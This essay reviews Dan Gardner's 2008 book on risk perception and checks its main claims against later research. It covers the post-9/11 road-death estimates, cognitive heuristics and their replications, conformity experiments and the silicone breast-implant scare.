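# Dan Gardner's Risk: The Science and Politics of Fear (2008)

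## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*Risk: The Science and Politics of Fear* (2008) is a book by the Canadian journalist Dan Gardner about why people in rich countries often fear the wrong things. Gardner trained in history and law and worked as a political adviser before becoming a journalist in 1997. He was a columnist and senior writer at the *Ottawa Citizen* when *Risk*, his first book, came out. He later wrote *Future Babble*, about the failures of expert prediction, and co-wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

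McClelland & Stewart published *Risk* in Canada in April 2008, and Virgin Books published it in Britain the same year. Dutton published it in the United States, also in 2008, as *The Science of Fear*, with a subtitle about how people fear the wrong things and end up less safe as a result. The 2009 American paperback changed the subtitle to *How the Culture of Fear Manipulates Your Brain*. A few chapter titles also differ (chapter 1 is "The Risk Society" in Britain and "Prehistoric Refugee" in America), but the structure is the same. After a prologue and a first chapter that sets out the problem, chapters 2 to 5 cover the individual mind and chapter 6 covers the influence of other people. Chapter 7 is about those who sell fear, and chapter 8 is about the news. The next three chapters apply these ideas to crime, chemicals and terrorism, and the last argues that there has never been a better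 time to be alive.

*Risk* starts from what Gardner sees as a puzzle: people in Western countries are increasingly afraid, although by the broad measures he collects they live safer lives than anyone before them. A baby born in England in 1900 could expect to live 46 years, and one born in 2003 almost 80. In the United Kingdom, the share of babies and young children who died fell from 14 per cent in 1900 to 0.58 per cent in 1997. "We are the healthiest, wealthiest, and longest-lived people in history," he writes.

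The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who coined the term "risk society" in 1986, thought people were more afraid because modern technology had put them in more danger. Gardner answers him with the mortality figures, which are strong evidence against the claim that life has already become more dangerous but can't settle much about disasters that haven't happened yet. Gardner gives weaker support for his claim that people are increasingly afraid. In the opening chapter he cites a broad consensus among sociologists and a long list of scares, from herpes to road rage, but one could probably make such a list for most decades.

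Much of the book needs only the weaker claim that fear and danger are badly matched, which is better supported. Gardner cites a 1990 paper in which George Loewenstein and Jane Mather compared public concern about nine risks with objective measures of them. Concern sometimes rose and fell with the danger, and sometimes swung wildly with no connection to it. He also cites a 2007 survey in which Oxford researchers asked British women at what age a woman is most likely to get breast cancer. The risk rises with age, so the right answer was "80 and older". Only 0.7 per cent chose it, and more than half said age doesn't matter.

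Gardner gives three causes for the mismatch. He treats the human brain, which evolved for life in small bands of hunter-gatherers, as the basic one. Behr (2008), in a review of the book titled *Don't hit the panic button*, repeats its illustration of the time scale, in which a history of humanity with space in proportion to time would give 200 pages to nomadic hunter-gatherers, one page to settled farming and a final paragraph to the last two centuries. The second cause is the people and institutions that gain from fear, such as alarm companies, politicians, officials who want bigger budgets, activists and the news media. The third is culture, which affects what dangers a group will take seriously. Gardner's example is marijuana. A backpacker with the leaf on his T-shirt will dismiss evidence that the drug does harm, and a social conservative will seize on the same evidence, because both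 filter what they hear to fit their existing beliefs.

The first cause, a brain that has stayed the same for millennia, might explain why people misjudge risk, but not why they would be more afraid now than their grandparents were. To explain that, Gardner needs something that has changed, and his main candidate is the growing supply of frightening messages. Behr suggests another. People in the fourteenth century attributed calamity to Providence, whereas modern people choose their own diet and their own way home, and have only themselves to blame if something awful happens. He has no data for this, but such a sense of responsibility would raise anxiety even in a society where nobody was promoting fear.

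### Head and Gut

The psychological part of the argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of thinking, which psychologists call System One and System Two and Gardner calls Gut and Head. Gut is fast, unconscious judgment. People experience it as a hunch or a feeling of unease, and usually can't say where it came from. Head is slow, conscious reasoning, such as examining evidence or doing sums, and people can explain the reasons behind it.

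The usual example is a question about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. More than half of a group of students at Princeton and the University of Michigan answered ten cents, according to *Daniel Kahneman*, a strategy+business interview with the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. They could surely have done the algebra, but the first answer felt right, so they didn't check it.

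Gardner thinks fear works in much the same way. Gut supplies an answer at once, and Head could correct it but often doesn't. Scienceline's *The Science of Fear* (2008), another review, cites his comparison of Gut to "a caveman who wants to drive" and Head to "a bright-but-lazy teenager" who only reluctantly takes the wheel. Fear is harder to correct than a wrong sum, because checking it takes figures that most people don't have to hand, and the feeling can persist even after they see them. Gut relies on a few rules of thumb. Psychologists still dispute whether Gut and Head are two separate systems.

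### The 1,595 road deaths

The prologue describes a case in which, Gardner argues, misjudged risk killed people. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous. Gardner writes that the switch caused 1,595 additional deaths on American roads within a year, more than half the toll of the attacks. Almost nobody noticed, because each death looked like an ordinary accident.

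The number comes from Gigerenzer (2006), *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, was studying how people react to "dread risks", unlikely events that kill many people at once. To test whether fear of flying had pushed people onto the roads, he looked for less flying, more driving and more fatal crashes. Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12 per cent lower in December. Before the attacks, miles driven were 0.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. The increase grew to about 3 per cent for the next twelve months, then fell to 0.5 per cent. On rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, the increase was 5.2 per cent in the last three months of 2001.

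To estimate the extra deaths, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average because 2001 had already been running about nine fatal crashes a month higher before September. The actual counts exceeded these figures by 317 fatal crashes for October to December 2001 and 1,188 for January to September 2002, a total of 1,505. There were 1.06 deaths per fatal crash in those years, which gives 1,595 extra deaths (1,505 × 1.06).

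Gardner's retelling is a little loose. He says that Gigerenzer compared the five years before the attacks with the five years after, but the paper is from early 2006 and its analysis covers only 18 months after them. He also says that road deaths "soared", but the surplus was about 125 fatal crashes a month, or roughly 4 per cent of the normal 2,500 to 3,500. That is not much bigger than the largest deviation that a typical month showed during the five baseline years, which was about 115. The pattern looks real, though, because it held for twelve months in a row and then stopped.

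Attributing all the surplus deaths to people avoiding planes assumes that nothing else raised the toll that year. Gigerenzer warned that a study of this kind can't rule out every alternative. In his own figures, the extra driving on rural interstates faded during 2002, from 5.2 per cent to 3.7 and then 2.2, while surplus crashes rose from about 106 a month in late 2001 to 132 a month over the following nine months. Total driving did stay high, but if the surplus deaths came from long car journeys in place of flights, one would expect them to fall as those journeys became less common.

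Other researchers got quite different estimates. University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, projecting from earlier months of 2000 and 2001, found 1,018 more deaths than expected in the last three months of 2001 alone. That is about three times what Gigerenzer's method gives for the same months. A team of Cornell economists at first put the toll at 1,200, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). Their final estimate was 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps as many as 2,300 in all. The figure of 1,595 is therefore a rough estimate, though not an especially high one.

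There is also a case that the attacks led to few or no extra road deaths. Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, tested Gigerenzer's earlier, three-month version of the claim and found no significant national rise in either miles driven or road deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, argue that the 2.9 per cent growth in driving after the attacks was to be expected, because American driving grew by an average of 2.91 per cent a year between 1970 and 2004. This objection seems weaker given that growth had been well below that average before the attacks and fell below it again a year later. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered in 2012 with figures for each state. According to Ayton and colleagues, the pair found that monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with a usual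 rise of 9.9. Driving increased most in states with plenty of highway per inhabitant, and road deaths rose in the states where driving increased.

Americans probably did drive more, but it is much less clear whether the extra driving accounts for most of the extra deaths. Sivak and Flannagan found that miles driven on rural interstates were 4 per cent above expectation, while deaths there were only 1 per cent above. Local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase in deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of it. Long trips begin and end on local roads, but this pattern is still odd if the main cause was people driving across the country instead of flying. The Cornell economists estimated that added miles explained about 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month they had found. Su and colleagues found a rise in deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed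 it to stress, which makes people drive badly.

The stress explanation has recently gained some support. In *The Death Toll of a Mass Shooting Doesn’t End at the Scene*, Patel, Worsham and Jena (2026) studied US traffic deaths on the day after each of the ten deadliest mass shootings in a 15-year period. Deaths rose by an average of 14.3 per cent, or about 20 additional deaths nationwide. When the researchers reran the analysis 10,000 times with random dates, they found a jump that large only once. Shootings in which nobody died, and which drew far less attention, had no such effect. A mass shooting gives nobody a reason to drive rather than fly, so drivers who are upset, or distracted by something like phone alerts, seem able to raise the toll without any change in how people travel. However, the study found a one-day rise, which is very different from a rise lasting twelve months.

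The cause matters because Gardner uses the case to argue that frightened people made a bad choice and would have chosen better had they looked at the odds. Stress behind the wheel isn't a choice, and knowing the odds wouldn't cure it. Also, not everyone who avoided airports was afraid. Garrick Blalock, one of the Cornell economists, told The Cornell Daily Sun that people were "either afraid to fly, or they were discouraged by the security hassles".

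Ayton and colleagues also question the use of hindsight, since travellers in late 2001 couldn't know that the hijackings would not be repeated, and someone did try to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks later. Gardner has a good reply. He cites a calculation that if terrorists destroyed one passenger jet in the United States every week, a person who flew once a month would have only a 1-in-135,000 chance of dying that way in a year, compared with a 1-in-6,000 chance of dying in a car crash. The car figure covers all of a person's driving, so the comparison isn't quite like for like, but the gap is very wide.

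Fear of one kind of transport doesn't always drive people to a more dangerous one. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months, yet Gigerenzer reports that road traffic and fatal highway accidents fell. The results in London, where bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in July 2005, were between the Spanish and American ones. Over the following months, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than past trends predicted and 10.6 per cent more cycling. There were 214 more cyclist casualties than predicted in the second half of the year, an increase of 15.4 per cent, but car casualties didn't rise. Many Americans could simply switch to a car, but few Londoners could. This evidence suggests that the harm a scare causes depends heavily on what people can do instead, a less purely psychological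 explanation than the prologue's.

### Reception

Reviewers liked the book. The historian J.L. Granatstein (2008), in *Risk*, called it "a careful, taut analysis", and Sullivan (2008), in *Fear Itself*, was convinced by its account of how rules that once kept hunter-gatherers alive now mislead people and help others to manipulate them. Behr admired Gardner's dissection of bogus claims in advertising and politics, but noted that the only remedy he offers is to think harder. Hansen (2008), in *Risk*, found the book both fascinating and frustrating to read, because the reader learns that many fears are exaggerated but that a Stone Age brain will apparently go on having them. Scienceline's reviewer found some stretches long-winded because they detail the mechanics of several studies that all prove the same point.

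The warmest review came from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who said in *Book Review* (April 2009) that he wished he had written the book and that everyone should be required to read it. He especially liked that Gardner had found obscure experiments, since most popular authors reuse the same dozen. His one complaint was that Gardner made up his own names for well-known heuristics, which would confuse newcomers when they read any other book on the subject. He included a conversion chart for readers to tape inside the cover.

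Paul Slovic, the University of Oregon psychologist who helped found the study of risk perception, praised Gardner for presenting researchers' findings in a "scientifically accurate way" and wrote that the book might change the world. But Slovic had an interest in the book. Gardner's own page for *Risk*, which carries the endorsement, describes Gardner as "working with" Slovic, and Penguin Random House advertises Slovic's "exclusive cooperation" on its page for *The Science of Fear*. Slovic's praise is decent evidence that Gardner reported the research faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the research was right.

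## How does Gut judge danger, and has the research held up?

Some of the findings Gardner reported have held up better than others. He explains Gut through four rules of thumb and renames three of them. He calls the availability heuristic the Example Rule, the representativeness heuristic the Rule of Typical Things, and the affect heuristic the Good-Bad Rule. His name for the fourth, the Anchoring Rule, is close to the usual one. As Schneier warned, readers who go further will need the standard names.

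### Examples, types and anchors

Under the Example Rule, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because people encounter more examples of common things, but it fails when something else makes the examples memorable. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky played people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

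In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to causes of death by giving people pairs of causes and asking which killed more Americans. Strokes killed nearly twice as many as all accidents combined, yet about four in five people picked accidents. According to *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012), most of the judgments could be predicted from whether someone close had died of the cause and how often people had heard about it in the media.

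The errors are well established, but the Example Rule isn't the only possible explanation. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four possible mechanisms against people's answers, and two fit almost equally well. One was recall of actual cases, and the other was "regressed frequency", the idea that people have a fair sense of how often each cause kills but their estimates lean towards the average, so they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. That would produce much of the same pattern without any vivid examples.

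The Rule of Typical Things makes people judge likelihood by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky described a man's personality and habits, and told people that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, people relied mostly on the description and gave too little weight to the makeup of the group. The rule can mislead people about danger because a detailed scenario can feel more plausible than a vague one, although each added step makes it less likely. Gardner's example is the case for invading Iraq, which needed six things to happen in a row, from Saddam Hussein seeking nuclear materials to terrorists successfully setting off a bomb in an American city. If each step had an even chance of following from the last, the probability of all six would be under 2 per cent (0.5 to the sixth power).

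In the standard demonstration of anchoring, from 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some German students whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. Then they asked all of them to estimate his age at death. Both numbers are absurd, but the students who had heard 9 guessed 50 on average, and those who had heard 140 guessed 67. (He was 78.) Anchoring has probably held up best of the four rules. When a large group of laboratories jointly repeated a set of classic experiments in 2014, they found strong anchoring effects.

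### The Good-Bad Rule

Gardner explains this rule in the fourth chapter, *Nothing More Than Feelings*. It grew out of an odd result in Slovic's surveys, which asked people to rate the risks and benefits of 90 activities and technologies. The riskier something seemed to people, the less useful they thought it was. But risk and benefit can both be high, as with a new drug, or both low, as with watching football on the sofa. If anything, they should rise together, since few people would put up with something dangerous that did no good.

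Slovic and his doctoral student Ali Alhakami suspected that people's ratings of risk and benefit had a single source. When people hear "nuclear power", they get a quick bad feeling before they have thought about it, and that feeling leads them to rate the risk as high and the benefit as low.

With two colleagues, they tested this in two experiments, reported in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000). In one, students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of things like chemical plants, mobile phones and air travel, and half the students had only a few seconds per answer. Hurrying leaves less time for reasoning, so if the link between the two ratings came from feeling, it should have been stronger in the hurried group, and it was. In the other, students at the University of Oregon rated a technology, read a few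 paragraphs about its benefits and then rated it again. The text raised their opinion of the benefits in about half the cases. Most of those who thought better of the benefits also lowered their estimate of the risk, though they had read nothing about it.

A bad feeling can also spread from one danger to others. Eric Johnson and Tversky had Stanford students read a story about a single death and then estimate how many people die from each of a list of causes. Gardner reports that a story about a fire raised the estimates by 14 per cent overall, one about leukaemia by 73 per cent and one about a murder by 144 per cent (p. 76). The Example Rule can't easily explain this, because a murder story contains no examples of people dying of leukaemia.

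Strong feeling seems to make people neglect probability too. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The students offered $18 when the chance of the loss was 99 per cent and $1 when it was 1 per cent. Other students, faced with a possible electric shock that was painful but not dangerous, offered $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance of it and $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. Making the shock 99 times less likely lowered the price by less than a third. Gardner calls the answers about money "perfect rationality" (page 85), which is too generous, since a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 is worth only 20 cents. But the difference between the two groups is large, and it helps to explain why telling frightened people that the odds are tiny often does little to calm them. In one of Slovic's surveys, a third of people said that a one-in-10-million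 lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was not too small to worry about.

The Oregon experiment's result has since held up in a serious test. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each person rated the technologies, read that their risks or benefits were high or low, and rated them again on a ten-point scale.

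| What people read | What the Good-Bad Rule predicts | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went in the predicted direction, though none was much more than a point. The fourth is a problem for the theory. If one good-or-bad feeling drove both ratings, learning that natural gas can't light a house or run a fridge should have made gas seem worse, and therefore riskier, but it didn't. Efendić and colleagues suggest that such news may be too dull to stir any feeling. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, in which case some ordinary reasoning goes into these ratings too.

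The replication supports the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit more than it supports Gardner's explanation of it. As Efendić and colleagues point out, neither they nor the original team showed that feelings cause the link. People might hear "risky" as another word for bad and "beneficial" as another word for good. The replication also didn't repeat the time-pressure experiment, which is more direct evidence that fast thinking is responsible. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund and colleagues (2020) argued that people in these studies had always rated risk and benefit together, and that comparing them side by side might itself produce the contrast. But their own work still found the link across many more hazards.

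### Examples or feelings?

Gardner admits on pages 75 and 76 that psychologists couldn't yet tell which rule was behind a given fear. For example, people overestimate how many deaths cancer causes. The Example Rule could explain this, because the media cover cancer heavily, but so could the Good-Bad Rule, because the word itself is frightening.

Four years later, Pachur and colleagues compared the two. In their second study, students judged which of two causes of death killed more people. They also reported how many cases they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and how much they dreaded each cause. Recalled cases predicted 81.5 per cent of the students' choices and dread predicted 76.7 per cent. The gap disappeared when students were asked which cause they were at greater risk of dying from, or how much public money should go to saving one person from a given cause. Feelings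 seem to matter more when the question brings an individual to mind.

These percentages cover only about a fifth of the pairs, those for which every measure gave an answer. Recall alone could decide only 29 per cent of all pairs, because most students knew few people who had died of anything on the list. The answers of about a third of the students fitted a model in which people try recall first and fall back on dread, and those of another third fitted a blend of the two. So Gardner's guess that both rules are often at work looks right for most people, though the Good-Bad Rule is perhaps less dominant than his chapter suggests.

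A second result counts against the simple version of Gardner's argument, in which people think a danger is common because they see it on television. Once Pachur and colleagues had accounted for dread and personal experience, the cases that students remembered from the media did not help explain their judgments of how common each cause of death was. Those judgments mostly did not follow the news, though there were exceptions such as homicide. It was only the 15th most common cause of death on the list but the fourth most common in what students recalled from the media, and they guessed that it was eighth. Coverage could still influence judgments by raising dread instead of supplying examples, and the study offers little evidence about new scares because most of the causes were familiar.

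All of this evidence was correlational. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to settle the question by experiment, asking 143 Americans to think of either two or eight people they knew who had died of a given cause, and showing them a disturbing picture of it or no picture. Being asked for eight rather than two raised both their estimates of the death toll and the value they put on saving a life, and recall had a stronger effect than the pictures. But the comparison was unfair, because the pictures shifted people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale. Also, in 63 per cent of cases people couldn't think of anyone, so the number eight may have worked mainly as a hint that the cause was common, or even as an anchor. The data fit the idea that remembering cases changes how people feel, and the feeling then changes the judgment, which would make the two rules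 partly one process.

### Stories and numbers

Chapter 5 argues that people are good with stories and bad with numbers, but two of its examples have held up poorly. One is an experiment by Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein on giving to African famine relief. An appeal that profiled a seven-year-old girl raised much more than one that gave statistics. It also raised more than an appeal that combined the two, as if the numbers had reduced people's sympathy.

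In another experiment from the same series, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people $5 each and invited them to give some of it away. Those who saw a picture and description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read statistics gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims. Thinking about the inconsistency removed it, but only by making people less generous to the girl. Gardner generally advises people to think harder, which in this experiment helped neither the girl nor the statistical victims.

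The effect may not exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists a single attempt to repeat the work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which failed and found an effect of practically zero. That study used hypothetical donations, and people might behave differently with real money. But UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a review in which the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments. Pooled results from 22 earlier experiments had already shown only a weak correlation, about 0.05. None of this research measured fear, so a moving story might still make a danger feel larger, but Gardner's evidence that one face moves people more than many numbers is now weak.

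The other exhibit is basketball's "hot hand", the belief that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. Gardner says that Tversky, Thomas Gilovich and Robert Vallone proved it to be a myth. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the method. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and works out what share of the flips that came straight after a head were also heads. Six of the eight possible sequences contain such a flip:

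- HHH gives a share of 1
- HHT gives ½
- HTH, HTT and THT give 0
- THH gives 1

The average is 2½ divided by 6, or about 42 per cent, although the coin is fair. So in short records, a player with no hot hand should appear to do worse after a run of hits. The original study found that players did about equally well after runs of hits and misses, which was a sign of streakiness. Once this bias is corrected, players in the study's controlled shooting test did about 13 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses. Gardner couldn't have known this in 2008. His point about gamblers stands, because past results don't affect the next coin flip or roulette spin, but the basketball fans he presents as fooled by randomness were at least partly right.

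### Does the mind have two systems?

The division into Gut and Head assumes that speed, lack of awareness, lack of effort and lack of control go together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that these qualities don't reliably occur together. A practised driver changes gear on purpose but without thinking about it, which makes the act intentional like Head and effortless like Gut. If many mental processes mix these qualities, sorting them into two systems explains very little.

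Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replied in the same year that most defenders of the two-system view had already given up the claim that each system's qualities always occur together. These defenders still make the narrower claim that some responses arise automatically, while others need working memory, the limited capacity for holding things in mind and manipulating them. The other qualities are only loosely associated with this distinction.

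Much of Gardner's argument needs only the narrow claim that people have quick first answers and leave many of them unchecked, as with the bat and the ball. But he also says that Gut is a "black box" and that Head makes up reasons when it has none. His main evidence (pages 70 and 71) is Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had separated their brain hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Gazzaniga sent an instruction to walk to one patient's right hemisphere only. The man got up. When Gazzaniga asked why, the man's left hemisphere, which hadn't received the instruction, answered that he was going for a soda. It's a wonderful experiment, but this patient's situation is quite different from that of an ordinary person explaining a dislike of nuclear power. Gardner partly concedes this, writing that such explanations may be accurate, invented or a bit of both.

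### Is intuition really so bad?

Gigerenzer, whose estimate of the road deaths opens the book, has long argued that rules of thumb mostly suit the conditions people use them in. Research on causes of death gives him some support, as the Example Rule is a decent method for someone without mortality statistics. In Pachur and colleagues' second study, the number of cases students recalled from their own circle correlated at 0.82 with the actual death tolls. When students could rely on such memories, they picked the deadlier cause 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when they couldn't.

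Gardner could accept nearly all of this. He thinks Gut works well in the conditions that shaped it and fails in modern ones, and he doesn't want people to ignore their intuitions altogether. He thinks stories about silicone breast implants misled almost everyone, but he still writes that they were "certainly grounds for concern and aggressive research". He and Gigerenzer disagree mainly about how often modern life misleads Gut.

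The evolutionary part of the account is harder to test. Critics such as the philosopher David Buller argue that early humans lived in many different environments and that evolution didn't stop with the Stone Age, so people did not inherit a single, fixed Stone Age mind. The experiments in the book can't settle this, because people would give the same answers if they had learned these habits in childhood. People clearly learn some of their fears, such as unease at the word "nuclear", which doctors dropped from the name of magnetic resonance imaging because they worried it would put patients off. The evolutionary account has better support when it comes to numbers. Gardner cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who notes that rats and dolphins can tell two from four but struggle as the numbers rise, and that people, too, are slower to add 4 and 5 than 2 and 3. An inherited number sense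 would explain both findings.

If the trouble lies in how modern life presents information, presenting it differently should help, and Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that it can. Suppose 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm in 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Few people can work out from this how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have cancer. It is much easier when the same information is given as counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the answer is 8 in 103, or about 8 per cent. Across a set of such problems, using counts instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 per cent.

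Stating a risk as a number of people rather than a percentage makes the sums easier, but it can also make the risk more frightening. Slovic's team asked forensic psychiatrists whether to release a patient. When told that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, 21 per cent refused. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41 per cent refused (Gardner, page 83). The second wording makes it easy to picture somebody being violent.

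Skill with numbers gives some protection. Ellen Peters, Slovic and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who were poor with numbers judged such a patient more dangerous when the risk was given as 10 people in 100 rather than 10 per cent, while people good with numbers gave much the same answer either way. Gardner is pessimistic about numeracy. He cites a poll in which 45 per cent of Canadians didn't know how many millions are in a billion, and says that even numerate people don't feel numbers. Peters's team found signs that numerate people do feel them, and that the feeling can mislead them. The team asked some people to rate a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Others rated the same bet with a five-cent loss instead of nothing, which is plainly worse. The highly numerate rated the worse bet as more attractive, apparently because $9 looks so good beside five cents.

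## How do media, marketers and politicians amplify fear?

Gut's mistakes would matter less if everyone made different ones. Gardner thinks other people and the news push everyone's mistakes in the same direction through a feedback loop. A newspaper reports a frightening case. Readers can easily recall it, so by the Example Rule they judge such cases common, and they pass their worry on to friends. Editors notice the worry and run more stories, while companies sell protection and politicians promise action. All of this gives the public more reason to think the danger is serious.

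### How worry spreads

Gardner begins the social part of his argument with conformity experiments from the 1950s. Solomon Asch placed one real subject in a group of accomplices and asked everyone easy questions about what they could see. The accomplices gave a wrong answer 12 times. Three-quarters of the subjects went along at least once, and overall, subjects conformed about a third of the time. In 1953, Richard Crutchfield sat people in cubicles with panels that supposedly showed the others' answers. When the panel showed everyone else picking a line that plainly wasn't the longest, 15 people out of 50 picked it too. When he asked people to continue a series of random numbers, which had no right answer, 79 per cent copied the group.

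Asch's result has held up well. When Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated his experiment in 2023, people again conformed about a third of the time. Paying them for correct answers reduced this only to a quarter.

Gardner describes an experiment in which higher stakes made people conform less on easy questions and more on hard ones. Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman asked people questions about pictures of suspects. They told some people that it was a pilot study, and others that police and courts would soon use the test and that the best scorers would win $20. When the pictures were easy to see, the higher stakes cut conformity from about a third to between 13 and 16 per cent. When the pictures flashed by too quickly, the higher stakes increased conformity and made people more confident in their answers. Gardner thinks people are most likely to follow the crowd on questions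 about risk, because those questions are usually both hard and important.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how this could spread a fear through a society. In his example, Alan says that an abandoned waste site is dangerous. Betty has no firm view and goes along with him. Carl sees that two people agree and joins them, so Deborah would have to contradict three people. Each of them behaves sensibly, but the group may know no more than Alan did.

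Once people hold such a belief, two other habits protect it. Like-minded people who discuss a danger tend to become more extreme in their views, partly because they share one-sided information and partly because nobody wants to be the least committed member of the group. People also accept evidence that suits them and look for flaws in the rest. Gardner cites a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same balanced evidence and both became surer of their views. This part of the argument now looks weaker, because Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read.

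Gardner says that worry spreads only as far as social networks do, and that this is why the panic over breast implants spread through the United States and Canada but hardly affected Europe. This limit can't explain why scares such as the one over herpes faded among the same people who had once been alarmed. Habituation, the gradual loss of attention to anything familiar, probably explains more of that decline in fear.

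### The breast-implant scare

Surgeons began using silicone breast implants in the early 1960s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let sales continue when it took charge of medical devices in 1976. Then Japanese doctors reported connective-tissue diseases, such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, in women who had received silicone injections. In 1982, an Australian report described similar diseases in three women with implants, and a woman in San Francisco sued the manufacturers. The press covered both stories, and more cases appeared. In 1990, the CBS presenter Connie Chung interviewed tearful women who blamed their implants for their illnesses. Headlines such as "Toxic Breasts" followed, and then a congressional hearing.

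In early 1992 the FDA gave manufacturers 90 days to show that silicone implants were safe. It found their evidence inadequate and banned the implants that April. The agency stressed that nobody had shown them to be dangerous either, but many people took the ban as proof that they were. Many also took a jury's award of $7.34 million to one woman as proof.

In 1994 implant manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement, including $1 billion for lawyers. To claim, a woman had to show that she had implants and one of the listed diseases, but not that the implants had caused the disease. Nearly half of all women with implants registered, and half of those said they were already ill. The fund couldn't pay them all. The manufacturer Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy, and the settlement collapsed.

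At the start of 1994 nobody had yet published a study comparing disease rates in women with and without implants. Marcia Angell, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showed why the stories couldn't replace one. There were about 100 million adult women in the United States. About 1 per cent had implants, and about 1 per cent had connective-tissue disease. If the two were unrelated, the number of women with both would be:

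100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10,000

A journalist could have interviewed a different sick woman with implants every day for 27 years without finding any evidence that implants cause disease. The calculation doesn't show that implants are safe, though. If they had raised the rate of disease by a fifth, there would have been 12,000 sick women with implants instead of 10,000, and no number of interviews would have revealed the difference.

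The first such study, from the Mayo Clinic, appeared in June 1994 and found no link. It covered only 749 women with implants, too few to rule out even a doubling of the risk, but later studies had similar results. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reviewed them all and found no evidence that implants were making women ill. Dow Corning emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 with a fund of more than $2 billion for over 360,000 claims, and the FDA lifted the ban in November 2006.

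Gardner's account ends there, but in 2011 the FDA identified a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. The agency has since received 1,380 reports that mention the disease, according to its *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*. By August 2022 it had counted 59 deaths worldwide (McCarty, 2022, *FDA reports 59 deaths across the globe due to lymphoma*). The main cause seems to be a textured implant surface. Citeline's *Cases Of Rare Lymphoma Linked To Breast Implants Increase* gives estimates of lifetime risk from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000 for women with textured implants. The cancer also occurs with saline-filled implants, which the 1992 ban didn't cover.

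The lymphoma came to light through reports of individual cases, the kind of evidence that had misled people about connective-tissue disease. Angell's arithmetic shows why such reports are much more informative about very rare diseases than common ones. In 2011 the FDA estimated that this lymphoma appears in the breast in about 3 in 100 million American women a year. At that rate, a million women with implants would have about one case every 33 years by chance, so even a handful of cases was a strong sign of a link.

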